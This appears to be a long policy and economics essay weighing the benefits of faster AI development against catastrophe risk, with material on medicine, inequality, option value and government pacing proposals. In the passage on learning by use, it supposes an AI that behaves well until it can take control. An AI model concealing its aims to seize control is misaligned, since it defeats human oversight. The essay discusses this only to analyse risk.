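AI has solved several famous problems in mathematics, and in November 2026 it led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. These results undermine the argument, once made by many sceptics, that AI could only repeat what people had already written. Anyone who expected little from AI in medicine because they thought it could not do original research should now expect more.

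Mathematics differs from medicine in two ways that affect how quickly AI can make progress. A mathematical problem contains all the information needed to solve it, whereas nobody has yet measured many of the facts that determine whether a drug works. A computer can also check a proof quickly, so AI can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks is slower because researchers have to wait to see which patients have one.

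A lack of data may be the bigger obstacle to finding cures. Daphne Koller, a pioneer of machine learning who founded a drug-discovery company, thinks the field needs 1,000 times more data, according to DeepTech深科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告* (2026). 林 describes how researchers used AI to design molecules to kill pancreatic cancer cells. Of the 45 molecules they tested, 20 had the intended effect on cells. But the researchers first had to test more than 11,000 other compounds in a laboratory and train the AI on the results.

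Better reasoning could still do a lot with existing data. Drugs are more than twice as likely to succeed if human genetic studies support their target, so some of the information needed to avoid failures is already available. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might find many other clues that researchers have missed. It could also design better experiments, which would reduce the need for new data.

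Suppose someone gives AI a 10% chance of becoming clever enough to find a treatment for ageing, and thinks there is a 30% chance that biology allows such a treatment at all. The chance of getting one is then 3%. If AI's success in mathematics raises the first figure to 90%, the chance of getting a treatment rises to 27%. Further success in mathematics can't raise it above 30%, the chance that biology allows one. AI's success in mathematics is also a reason to take its dangers more seriously.

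### How credible are the forecasts?

Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. Some of that progress has to happen in sequence, because researchers learn from one generation of drugs what to try next. If each generation takes 15 years, six or seven fit into a century. To fit that many into ten years, each would have to take about a year and a half, including trials. If the goal were only fifty years of progress in ten, each generation could take three years. Even if discovery were instant and trials took half as long, a generation would last more than five years.

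This objection is weaker for work that can happen in parallel. Thousands of AI systems could look for treatments for hundreds of diseases at once, and a treatment for one cancer rarely has to wait for another. Amodei's forecast is therefore most believable about how many promising treatments AI will find within ten years. It is less believable about how many will have reached patients by then, and least believable about the doubling of human lifespan, which requires both a biological breakthrough and a way to test it quickly.

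Suppose AI that surpasses the best medical researchers arrives in 2028. If it made drug discovery instant, its first typical drugs would win approval in about 2038 with trials as long as today's, or in about 2033 with trials half as long. Treatments for deadly diseases with few alternatives could arrive a few years earlier, since regulators often approve such drugs on less evidence. National death rates would fall later, as more people received the drugs. A treatment that slowed ageing might enter trials in the early 2030s, if biology allows one, but strong evidence that it lengthens human lives would be unlikely before the 2040s.

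Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because many new treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach people around the world. Yet in his models, the death rate falls as soon as a launch succeeds. That makes sense only if superintelligence could avoid most of the delays that would hold back slightly weaker systems. It might predict a drug's effects so accurately that regulators would accept much smaller trials, but they would first need evidence that its predictions were reliable.

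In his simplest model, a 15-year delay between the launch and the fall in death rates would lower the acceptable-risk threshold only from 97% to 96%, because most people would live long enough to benefit and would then gain more than a thousand years of life. With a 3% time discount, the same delay would lower the threshold from 44% to 26%.

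## What if the benefits reach only some people?

A new medicine helps only the people who can get it, and economic growth helps only the people whose incomes rise. Models that add up total income or years of life can leave this out, even though the same total can improve people's lives a lot or hardly at all, depending on how it is distributed.

If 100 people each have an income of 1 and AI doubles their total income from 100 to 200, sharing the gain equally gives everyone 2. If ten people take the whole gain, those ten have 11 each and the other ninety still have 1.

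The effect on well-being depends on risk aversion (γ). With log utility (γ = 1), equal sharing raises everyone's utility by ln 2, or 0.69. If ten people receive the whole gain, each one's utility rises by ln 11, or 2.40, but they are a tenth of the group, so average utility rises by 0.24. With γ = 2, utility is a constant minus 1/c, where c is income. Equal sharing then raises average utility by 1 − 1/2, or 0.50, while the concentrated gain raises it by a tenth of 1 − 1/11, or 0.09.

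| How 100 people divide an income of 200 | Change in average utility (γ = 1) | Change in average utility (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 2 | +0.69 | +0.50 |
| Ten people have 11, ninety have 1 | +0.24 | +0.09 |
| One person has 101, ninety-nine have 1 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Ten people have 11.9, ninety have 0.9 | +0.15 | −0.01 |

Concentration therefore discounts the benefits of AI. If ten people take the whole gain, the discount is about 65% with log utility and 82% with γ = 2. In the last row, ninety people lose a tenth of their income, and with γ = 2 average well-being falls slightly even though total income doubles. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) shows how such losses could occur, using a model in which AI cuts the wages of the workers it can replace while the economy as a whole grows. Taxing the winners and paying the losers could still leave everyone better off.

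The discount also lowers the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe. Suppose all 100 people start with the income of an average American, for whom Jones values a year of life at six years' consumption. With γ = 2, doubling total income would justify a 7.7% risk of catastrophe if everyone shares the gain equally, but only a 1.5% risk if ten people get all of it.

A similar calculation applies to longer lives. High-income countries have about a sixth of the world's people. If a treatment adds 20 years of life but reaches only those countries, the average gain is 3.3 years, and the threshold in Bostrom's simple rule falls from 33% to 8%. If it adds 1,360 years, the threshold falls only from 97% to 85%. But at that threshold, five out of six people would face an 85% risk of death and gain nothing if they survived, so considering only their own interests, they should accept no risk.

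### How long earlier medicines took to reach poor countries

Doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with combinations of antiretroviral drugs in 1996, and US deaths from AIDS fell by almost half the following year. Treatment cost at least $10,000 a year, far more than most African families or governments could pay. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking the drugs, or roughly 2% of those who needed them. AIDS was killing more than a million people a year worldwide, most of them in Africa.

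This wait ended largely because prices fell and donors paid for treatment, while better science contributed little. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination of HIV drugs for about $350 a year, which was possible because India did not yet grant patents on drug molecules. The Global Fund, which pays for treatment in poorer countries, began work in 2002, and the US government announced its own programme, PEPFAR, in 2003. By 2024, more than 20 million people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking HIV drugs. Politics also affected access. South Africa's government questioned whether HIV caused AIDS and held back treatment, which Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard later estimated led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

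Vaccines have also reached poorer countries late. The United States licensed a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in children, in 2000. Rwanda became the first low-income country to give it routinely in 2009, and India did not offer it nationwide until 2021. The first COVID-19 vaccines arrived sooner. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, and Ghana received doses through COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing scheme, less than three months later. But rich countries had bought most of the early supply. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three in four in high-income countries.

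The wait for a new drug can be much shorter. Lenacapavir, an injection that protects people from HIV for six months, won US approval in June 2025, and the first doses reached Eswatini and Zambia that November. Those shipments were tiny, but makers of generic drugs have agreed to sell it from 2027 for about $40 a year, compared with a US list price of about $28,000. The Global Fund and PEPFAR, which were created too late for many patients in the 1990s, already existed this time and helped arrange the early deliveries.

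Suppose faster AI development brings a cure in 2035 instead of 2040. Rich patients get it five years sooner. The table shows when poor patients would get it, depending on how long they have to wait after rich patients do.

| | Poor patients wait 15 years | Poor patients wait 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Invention in 2035 | 2050 | 2040 |
| Invention in 2040 | 2055 | 2045 |

If poor patients wait 5 years for a cure after its invention instead of 15, they gain twice as much as they would from its being invented five years earlier. They would therefore get the cure sooner if it were invented five years later but the wait were cut to 5 years. But for any given wait, if the cure is invented five years earlier, everyone gets it five years sooner. A long wait is thus a reason to improve access, but it is a reason to slow AI development only if slowing down would shorten the wait.

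### Would AI concentrate income?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI could make incomes far more unequal. People earn income from their labour or from capital, such as machines, buildings and computers. So far, the shortage of people to operate machines has limited inequality, because each new machine earned its owner less than the last and made workers more valuable. If robots could operate the machines, capital would keep earning good returns even as it accumulated, and almost all income would go to the owners of capital.

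Few people own much capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, and an ordinary house would contribute little to an automated economy.

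Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to grow further because rich people save more and can invest in fast-growing private companies closed to ordinary savers.

Poor countries may also stop catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average, because imported machines and methods made their workers much more productive. That advantage disappears if production no longer needs workers. Oil and minerals could not make up for the loss in most places, since natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income.

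Governments could redistribute the gains, but they may have less money to do it with. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that rich countries depend heavily on taxing wages. If AI replaces workers, this revenue could shrink just when people most need help.

How widely the benefits spread depends on how much AI can do without people. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find that workers keep a stable share of income if AI remains a tool people have to operate, but that if AI can do every essential task alone, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital.

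In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will approach 100%. For that to happen, either no job would be worth hiring people to do, or capital would have to grow forever without its returns falling too low to attract savers. He compares capital to water in a leaky bucket, which leaks faster as it fills until the leak matches the flow from the tap. Fast progress in AI makes the leak bigger, because each new generation of chips makes the last one less valuable. Capital's share might therefore stop rising at 50%, 60% or 70%.

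Workers could lose even if AI raises total income. Suppose they now earn 65% of a total income of 100, and AI doubles the total while cutting their share to 30%. Their pay falls from 65 to 60. If AI instead raises total income tenfold, their pay rises to 300 with the same 30% share. At that share, they earn more than before once total income reaches about 2.2 times its starting level, which takes 16 years at 5% growth. Trammell and Patel's argument is mainly about shares, but the benefit discount depends more on the incomes of people who are not rich. Very fast growth could raise those incomes a lot even in a very unequal economy.

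Cheaper products are another reason to expect wider benefits. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators between 1948 and 2001 kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations as extra profit, and that most of the rest went to consumers. AI companies may also have to compete on price. But a person with no wages and no wealth cannot buy even cheap goods without help. This problem rarely arose with earlier innovations because most adults could find work.

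### Plans for sharing the gains

If growth is very fast, a small tax could provide this help. In an economy ten times as large as today's, taxing all income at 5% and dividing the money equally would give everyone half of today's average income. But the tax would be difficult to collect. Trammell and Patel want a progressive tax on capital across the whole world, because investors can avoid a national one by putting new money elsewhere. For example, an investor with equal amounts in two countries could put all new investment in the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, the investor would have twice as much in that country as in the other after about a decade. If it earns 100%, this would take less than a year.

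Albrecht warns that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as production needs them, since less investment means fewer machines to work with and lower wages. Growiec and colleagues look further ahead, to an economy that no longer needs workers. They think the policies most likely to bring a lasting reduction in inequality are universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of productive assets, and a universal basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews other ideas, including windfall clauses, in which companies promise in advance to share extraordinary profits, and taxes on computing power.

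The most ambitious American plan is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to make the largest AI companies transfer half of their shares to a public fund. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and would initially pay each American about $1,000 a year (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*). Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, so such payments can last. The bill was still a proposal when the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* examined it in August 2026, and companies might challenge it as unconstitutional. It would also leave out most of the world. The same yearly payout divided among everyone on Earth would be about $43 each.

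OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026). At the $850 billion valuation in Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026), the stake would be worth about $125 per American. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, says he wants Americans to share in AI's success. Ethan Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) that AI companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A public stake could also make the government reluctant to slow AI development, because it would lose money if the companies' shares fell.

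President Trump has discussed public stakes in AI companies with the industry, but his administration had published no details by July, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes one idea, which is to put AI shares into "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The government pays $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The accounts invest in funds of US shares, so they may already capture a little of AI's profits.

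OpenAI's non-profit foundation adds some private money. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of it and promised to spend $25 billion, partly on curing diseases. The children's accounts and the foundation already exist, but both are very small compared with the change in incomes that Trammell and Patel describe. The two larger plans for public ownership, Sanders's fund and the OpenAI stake, had no law or funding behind them in the summer of 2026.

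### Do poor and sick people gain most from speed?

Bostrom claims that poor and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch. This is a stronger reason for speed on a prioritarian view, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait than people in rich countries, because although they are younger on average, their shorter life expectancy leaves them with fewer remaining years on average.

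Whether old people have a special claim depends on who counts as badly off. If it is people with few years left, priority goes to the old, who should want an early launch, but if it is people who have lived few years so far, priority goes to the young, who have time to wait. Bostrom rejects the second standard. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less time.

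His argument assumes that the worst-off people receive the benefits. He acknowledges that citizens of the country that leads AI development might gain more than others, but says that such questions "fall outside the scope of this paper". The history of HIV treatment suggests that these questions matter a great deal. The argument is stronger for old and sick people in rich countries, who could probably get a new treatment soon after its approval, than for poor people in poor countries, who may need it just as urgently.

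Jones also points out that poor people could rationally take bigger risks with their lives for a much higher standard of living, because extra consumption is worth more to them. By Jones's formula with γ = 2, an average American should accept up to a 1.7% risk of death for 10% more consumption. Someone with half as much to spend should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much only 0.8%.

These figures assume that everyone's consumption grows by the same percentage. If the poorer person's grew by only 2%, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 4% to 0.8%, the same as for the richer person who gains 10%. The formula also fails for the more than half of humanity who live on less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of average American consumption. Below that level, it implies that life is worse than death. Jones is probably right that poor people have more to gain from extra income,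 but his model cannot show how much risk they should accept for it.

### Does access depend on the pace of development?

Some people conclude the opposite, that slower development would give governments time to build institutions that share the gains. In his *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), the economist Matthew Weinzierl notes that the welfare state, the modern income tax and value added tax were each a response to a major economic change, and sometimes came late. If AI transforms the economy within ten years, a government that takes twenty to respond will leave many people without help.

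But the same history suggests that governments may waste the extra time. They usually build such institutions after a problem has become obvious, and a delay in AI development would also delay the problem. The Global Fund and PEPFAR began several years after the HIV drugs appeared, and by then millions of people who could have used the drugs had died. If scientists had invented the drugs five years later, governments might have started both programmes five years later.

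Slower AI development helps poor patients only if it shortens their wait for a treatment after its invention by more than it delays the invention. Many causes of that wait have little to do with how fast AI develops. Patents last for 20 years from filing, and a country without enough clinics will struggle to deliver a complicated treatment whenever it is invented. If these things determine the wait, faster development brings the treatment forward by the same number of years for rich and poor patients. Faster development could also shorten the wait if AI made drugs cheaper to produce or made poor countries richer. But it would lengthen the wait if new treatments arrived faster than health services could pay for them.

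The pace of AI development could matter more for who gets income than for who gets medicine, because an early advantage in owning capital may be permanent. Trammell and Patel think that without redistribution, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when AI replaces labour, or to their heirs. If governments could not tax those owners afterwards, spending a few years spreading ownership beforehand could affect incomes for generations. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracies, where they expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. If voters keep the power to tax capital, they can share the gains after AI arrives, and slowing its development would do much less to make incomes more equal.

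## What does a delay cost, and what can be learned by waiting?

Suppose AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived, and developers could have it ready in either 2035 or 2036. If they chose 2036, less than 1% of the people alive would die during the extra year, and the rest would get the same benefit a year later. The loss from the delay is therefore much smaller than the total benefit that arguments for speed usually describe.

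The loss from a delay also excludes anything people would get without stronger general AI. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. Forecasters would keep it even if every company stopped training larger general models. Barnett expects the big gains to come from general AI agents instead. If he is right, people who want faster frontier development can't cite the successes of specialised tools as reasons for it.

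### What is a year of progress worth?

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Matt Clancy asks what Americans would gain if income per person grew by 2.1% for one year, then returned to its usual 2% growth. Income per person is about $90,000, so the boost adds $90 that year, and incomes stay 0.1% higher afterwards. The average American is about 40 and has 25 working years left. At $90 a year, the boost is worth $2,250 per person, or $765 billion across 340 million people.

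Clancy assumes that medicine also advances 5% faster that year, which adds 0.005 years (just under two days) to life expectancy. He values a year of life at $282,000, the lowest official US estimate, so the extra days are worth $1,410 per person, or $479 billion in total. The income and health gains together come to about $1.2 trillion. The calculation leaves out discounting, population change and people not yet born, but Clancy gets the same total from a fuller model that includes them.

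The method in Clancy's essay, which is not about AI, also gives a rough estimate of the cost of delaying AI. Suppose AI would raise US growth from 2% to 3% and speed up gains in life expectancy by the same proportion. If it arrives a year late, Americans miss one year of the extra growth, which is ten times the boost Clancy considers. The loss is about $36,600 per person, or $12 trillion in total. If a life is worth $10 million, as Jones assumes, avoiding a 0.37% risk of death is worth the same amount. The delay would be worthwhile for Americans if it reduced everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points. If AI would raise growth only to 2.5%, a reduction of 0.2 points would be enough.

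These figures assume that everyone shares the gains, that AI does not radically extend life, and that getting the gains sooner is good in itself. The philosopher Toby Ord questions the last assumption in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*.

### Does faster progress also bring the end closer?

Ord imagines that science, the economy and every other kind of progress jump ahead by a year. If humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the much better quality they will have reached by the end. But if humanity will end because of something it invents, the jump brings that invention forward too, and people live through the same history with one year missing. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song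 fewer.

Ord argues that evidence about how much progress has improved people's lives cannot settle whether speeding it up is good, because that depends on what will eventually end humanity, which economists rarely discuss. Faster progress could still be justified. If the last years of human history will be ten times as good as today's, a 10% chance that the end date is fixed is enough to justify advancing progress, because a one-in-ten chance of gaining such a year makes up for the year lost. Ord's argument also doesn't challenge the claim that progress is better than stagnation.

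On a person-affecting view, an extinction thousands of years from now hardly matters, so Ord's argument applies only to extinction within a lifetime, which advanced AI might cause. If AI carries a 20% risk of killing everyone whenever developers build it, building it a year sooner shortens the average person's expected life by 0.2 years. That loss is small if AI would otherwise add centuries to people's lives, but serious if its benefits are modest.

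Ord's argument is about advancing all progress at once, and frontier AI is only one part of that progress. He accepts that advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others could be good even if advancing everything would be bad. An example would be speeding up safety research while frontier development continues at its present pace.

### How many deaths would a delay cause?

The simplest way to compare the harm from delay with the risk of catastrophe is to count deaths. About 62 million people die each year. With 8.3 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths. If AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.75 percentage points (62 ÷ 83) to prevent as many expected deaths as it allowed.

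Discounting the benefits reduces this figure proportionally. If AI has a 30% chance of ending death and the treatments would reach half of the people who need them, a year's delay leads to 0.3 × 0.5 × 62 million, or about 9 million, additional expected deaths. Reducing the risk by 0.11 percentage points is then enough to offset them.

The discount above weakens Barnett's case against a ten-year delay that would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If AI would prevent all deaths, he is clearly right to reject the delay, because it would have to cut the risk by 7.5 points to save as many lives as it lost. With the discount, it would have to cut the risk by 1.1 points, so he is only just right. If the chance of success were 20% instead of 30%, the delay would save more lives than it lost.

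Counting deaths ignores how much life each person loses. Most people who die in a given year are old, and curing the disease that killed them might give them another ten years. A catastrophe would take 40 years from the average person. If AI could cure diseases but not slow ageing, the break-even reduction for a year's delay would therefore be about a quarter as large, or 0.19 points, even if the cures were certain and reached everyone. The count also leaves out the prosperity people would enjoy sooner, which favours speed, and the future generations that extinction would prevent, which favour delay.

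### How long should a launch wait?

Bostrom uses a model of timing that compares years of life instead of deaths. Unlike his simple rule with the 97% threshold, it lets developers wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let x be the risk of catastrophe if they launch now, and k the rate at which the risk falls. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, and W the number of years people can expect to live after a safe one. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

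kx > m₀(1 − x) − 1/W

The left side is the yearly fall in catastrophe risk. On the right, m₀(1 − x) is the yearly chance that a person dies and misses a launch that would have succeeded. The term 1/W counts the year that people live while they wait as a benefit of delay.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and W at 1,400 years. A benefit discount lowers W, because people who survive the launch without getting the new medicine have only about 40 years left. W is 176 years (0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40) if the medicine has a 10% chance of arriving, and 53.6 years if it has a 1% chance. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by about a tenth each year (k = 0.1), the best wait is 0.3 years when the medicine is certain, 2.6 years when it has a 10% chance, and 14 years when it has a 1% chance. Bostrom's paper contains the model but not the discount, the discounted waits or the table below.

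| Benefit after a safe launch | Risk starts at 20%, k = 0.1 | Risk starts at 20%, k = 0.02 | Risk starts at 20%, k = 0.5 | Risk starts at 50%, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,360 extra years, certain | 0.3 years | No wait | 2.9 years | 9.5 years |
| 1,360 extra years, 10% chance | 2.6 years | No wait | 3.4 years | 12 years |
| 1,360 extra years, 1% chance | 14 years | 17 years | 5.6 years | 23 years |
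| 20 extra years, certain | 11 years | 3.8 years | 5.1 years | 20 years |

Cutting the chance of the medical benefit from 100% to 10% lengthens the best wait less than one might expect. Doubt makes the launch less urgent, but it also means that a catastrophe would destroy less, since people would probably not have had the extra centuries of life. Launching immediately also loses little at that chance. With a 20% risk and k of 0.1, it gives people 141 years on average, compared with 142 if they wait for the best moment. If the chance of the benefit is only 1%, the figures are 43 and 48 years, so launching immediately loses a much larger share of the years people can expect.

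How long to wait depends at least as much on the speed of safety research as on AI's benefits. If the risk falls very quickly, even someone optimistic about the benefits should wait about three years. If it falls by only 2% a year, waiting reduces it so little that only someone who expects little from AI should wait.

#### The death rate in the model is too high

Bostrom's model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. To give the average person 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. That would mean more than 200 million deaths in the first year, compared with the actual 62 million. The death rate among people now alive will start low and become much higher as the young grow old.

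With the actual death rate of about 0.75%, the best wait for someone certain of gaining 1,360 extra years is about 11 years instead of 0.3. Accounting for the ageing of today's population would shorten it slightly, and doubt about the benefit would lengthen it. Bostrom's advice to launch quickly at a 20% risk therefore depends partly on a simplified death rate, although a time discount or a different rate of safety progress would also change the best wait.

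Better medicine developed without superintelligence would also reduce the harm from waiting. Bostrom imagines a treatment that cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch and face less risk of dying in the meantime than they would in ten years at today's death rates. Specialised AI that improves medicine would have the same effect, and would also leave fewer benefits that only superintelligence could bring.

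#### Safety research may depend on frontier AI

The model treats k as fixed, but slowing AI development may also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, although they oppose racing. Safety researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weak ones may not carry over, and powerful AI could do some of the research itself. Researchers limited to today's models for ten years might learn much less than they would if the models kept improving.

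Bostrom responds to this problem by dividing the wait into two parts. Before the dangerous system exists, safety research advances at a moderate pace. Once it exists, researchers can test it directly, and he expects rapid progress that slows after a year or so. He therefore advises moving quickly and then pausing, in many of his scenarios for months or a few years. This plan works only if developers stop when the system is ready, which is when competition is likely to be most intense.

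In another version of the model, developers run a new safety test each time they reduce the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk fails such a test 20% of the time, so the tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Under the best plan, developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than setting a date in advance.

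### When is it worth waiting to learn?

Waiting can also reveal how large the benefits are. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Suppose building AI has a 30% chance of producing a gain of 100 and a 70% chance of producing a gain of 5. Either way, it carries a 5% risk of a catastrophe, which would produce a loss of 500 instead. The average gain without a catastrophe is 33.5, so launching now is worth 0.95 × 33.5 − 0.05 × 500, or about 6.8. That is better than never building AI, which is worth zero.

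Now suppose developers can wait until they know which gain to expect. If it is 100, launching is worth 0.95 × 100 − 25, or 70. If it is 5, launching is worth about −20, so they don't launch. A 30% chance of 70 is worth 21. If the delay reduces that by 5%, waiting is worth 20, almost three times as much as launching now. Waiting would still be slightly better if the delay reduced the value by two-thirds, or if it reduced the value by 5% and developers had only a 3% chance of learning which gain to expect.

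If developers learn nothing by waiting, though, waiting is worth 95% of 6.8, or 6.5, and launching now is better. The same is true if what they learn would not change their decision. If the smaller gain were 30 instead of 5, for example, launching would be worthwhile in both cases, so there would be no point in delaying to find out which gain to expect. Doubt about the benefits therefore favours waiting only if developers can reduce that doubt by waiting and would have reason not to build if the news were disappointing.

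The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if preserved. If people preserve the area, they can still develop it later, but if they develop it, they can't restore it afterward. A planner should therefore require more than a positive expected value before developing it, even if the planner isn't averse to risk.

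Launching superintelligence may be even harder to reverse than building on wild land. But waiting is also irreversible for the people who die in the meantime. Option value is a reason to delay only if what we learn by waiting is worth more than those lives, and that depends on how we learn it.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In some economic models, people learn about a new technology just by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch to a faster-growing technology that may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some of the industries that switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers people's estimate of the chance that the technology is disastrous. Suppose they start with an estimate of 20%, and a disastrous technology has a 10% chance each year of causing a disaster.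 After ten years without one, the estimate falls to about 8%. The best policy in the model is to start with the least dangerous industries and add others as confidence grows.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be best to adopt a technology more slowly when it promises faster growth. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. If they are right, the very large benefits that developers promise are partly a reason for patience. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), the result holds when the damage is large. It also depends on damage increasing with capability, which may not be true of every harm.

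Joshua Gans reaches the opposite conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) because his model assumes that people discover harms only by using AI, and that wider use reveals them sooner. Suppose a year of AI use brings a benefit of 1 but has a 40% chance of causing damage of 3. The expected value is 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, so using AI for only one year is a mistake. But if people find out during that year whether AI is harmful, they can stop if it is, which leaves a 60% chance of a benefit of 1 in the second year. The two years together are worth −0.2 + 0.6, or 0.4, so people should start using AI despite the expected loss in the first year.

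This works only if people can stop. If they can't, they also face a 40% chance of a second harmful year worth −2, which lowers the total to −0.4. Gans finds that when use is irreversible, even a planner who is optimistic about AI may do best to start on a limited scale.

Gans's argument for learning by use is convincing for the harms he has in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. It does not extend to extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it. Smaller accidents might give a warning, but an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control would cause no such accidents beforehand.

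Learning by use helps much more with doubts about benefits. People can already use existing AI to find out whether agents shorten clinical trials, whether companies reorganise their work and whether poor countries get access. Results from the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib will be better evidence about AI-designed drugs than another year of argument. People can learn all this by adopting today's systems quickly, without building stronger ones. But using today's systems can't show whether superintelligence could slow ageing, so anyone whose case for speed rests on that possibility will learn less from a delay in building stronger systems.

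#### Adjustable speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model learning both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. Scaling up faster reveals more but can't be undone, while waiting reveals some things safely but postpones the benefits. In the model, a company controls the pace, may know more than the government, and cares less than the public about harms or more about gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the government can best protect the public in the worst case by limiting how fast the company can scale up, adjusting the limit as evidence arrives, and leaving the company free to go slower. This approach also works if a slower pace gives society time to reduce the harms.

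The proof is a good argument for choosing an adjustable limit instead of a fixed date or a permanent ban. It does not show how high the limit should be. The government still has to work that out from its own estimates of the benefits and dangers, so uncertainty about the benefits also affects the limit.

A government can also keep its options open without slowing AI development yet. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that democratic governments avoid heavy regulation now while building the ability to regulate competently later. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Governments lose little by making such preparations if AI turns out to be safe. The preparations also make any later evidence of danger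 more useful, because governments will be better able to act on it.

### What might pacing achieve?

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four ways a government could slow frontier AI development. It could temporarily stop companies from improving their models and make them use all their computing power to serve customers. It could reserve minimum shares of that power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. It could require companies to do AI research only with models they finished training at least nine months earlier. Or it could let outside assessors judge each company's risk and cap that risk, for example at 1% a month.

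The group would rather slow down late than early, because development is more dangerous once AI is doing most of the research, and by then researchers also have better AI to help with safety. A fixed limit on computing power adds most of the time too early, when AI is still fairly weak. A cap on risk would add time when the danger is greatest, but it relies on accurate assessors who can resist pressure from the companies.

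In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan turns these proposals into a numerical scenario. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all programming to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, and the risk of catastrophe over that period is 75%. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so development can run at most 12 months behind the full-speed schedule.

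Under one of his rules, a company spends 12 months using all its computing power for safety research, then resumes development at the original pace. Because computing power quadruples during that year, the company can repeat the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It uses the rest for more safety research. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but they get nothing for the first two and a half years.

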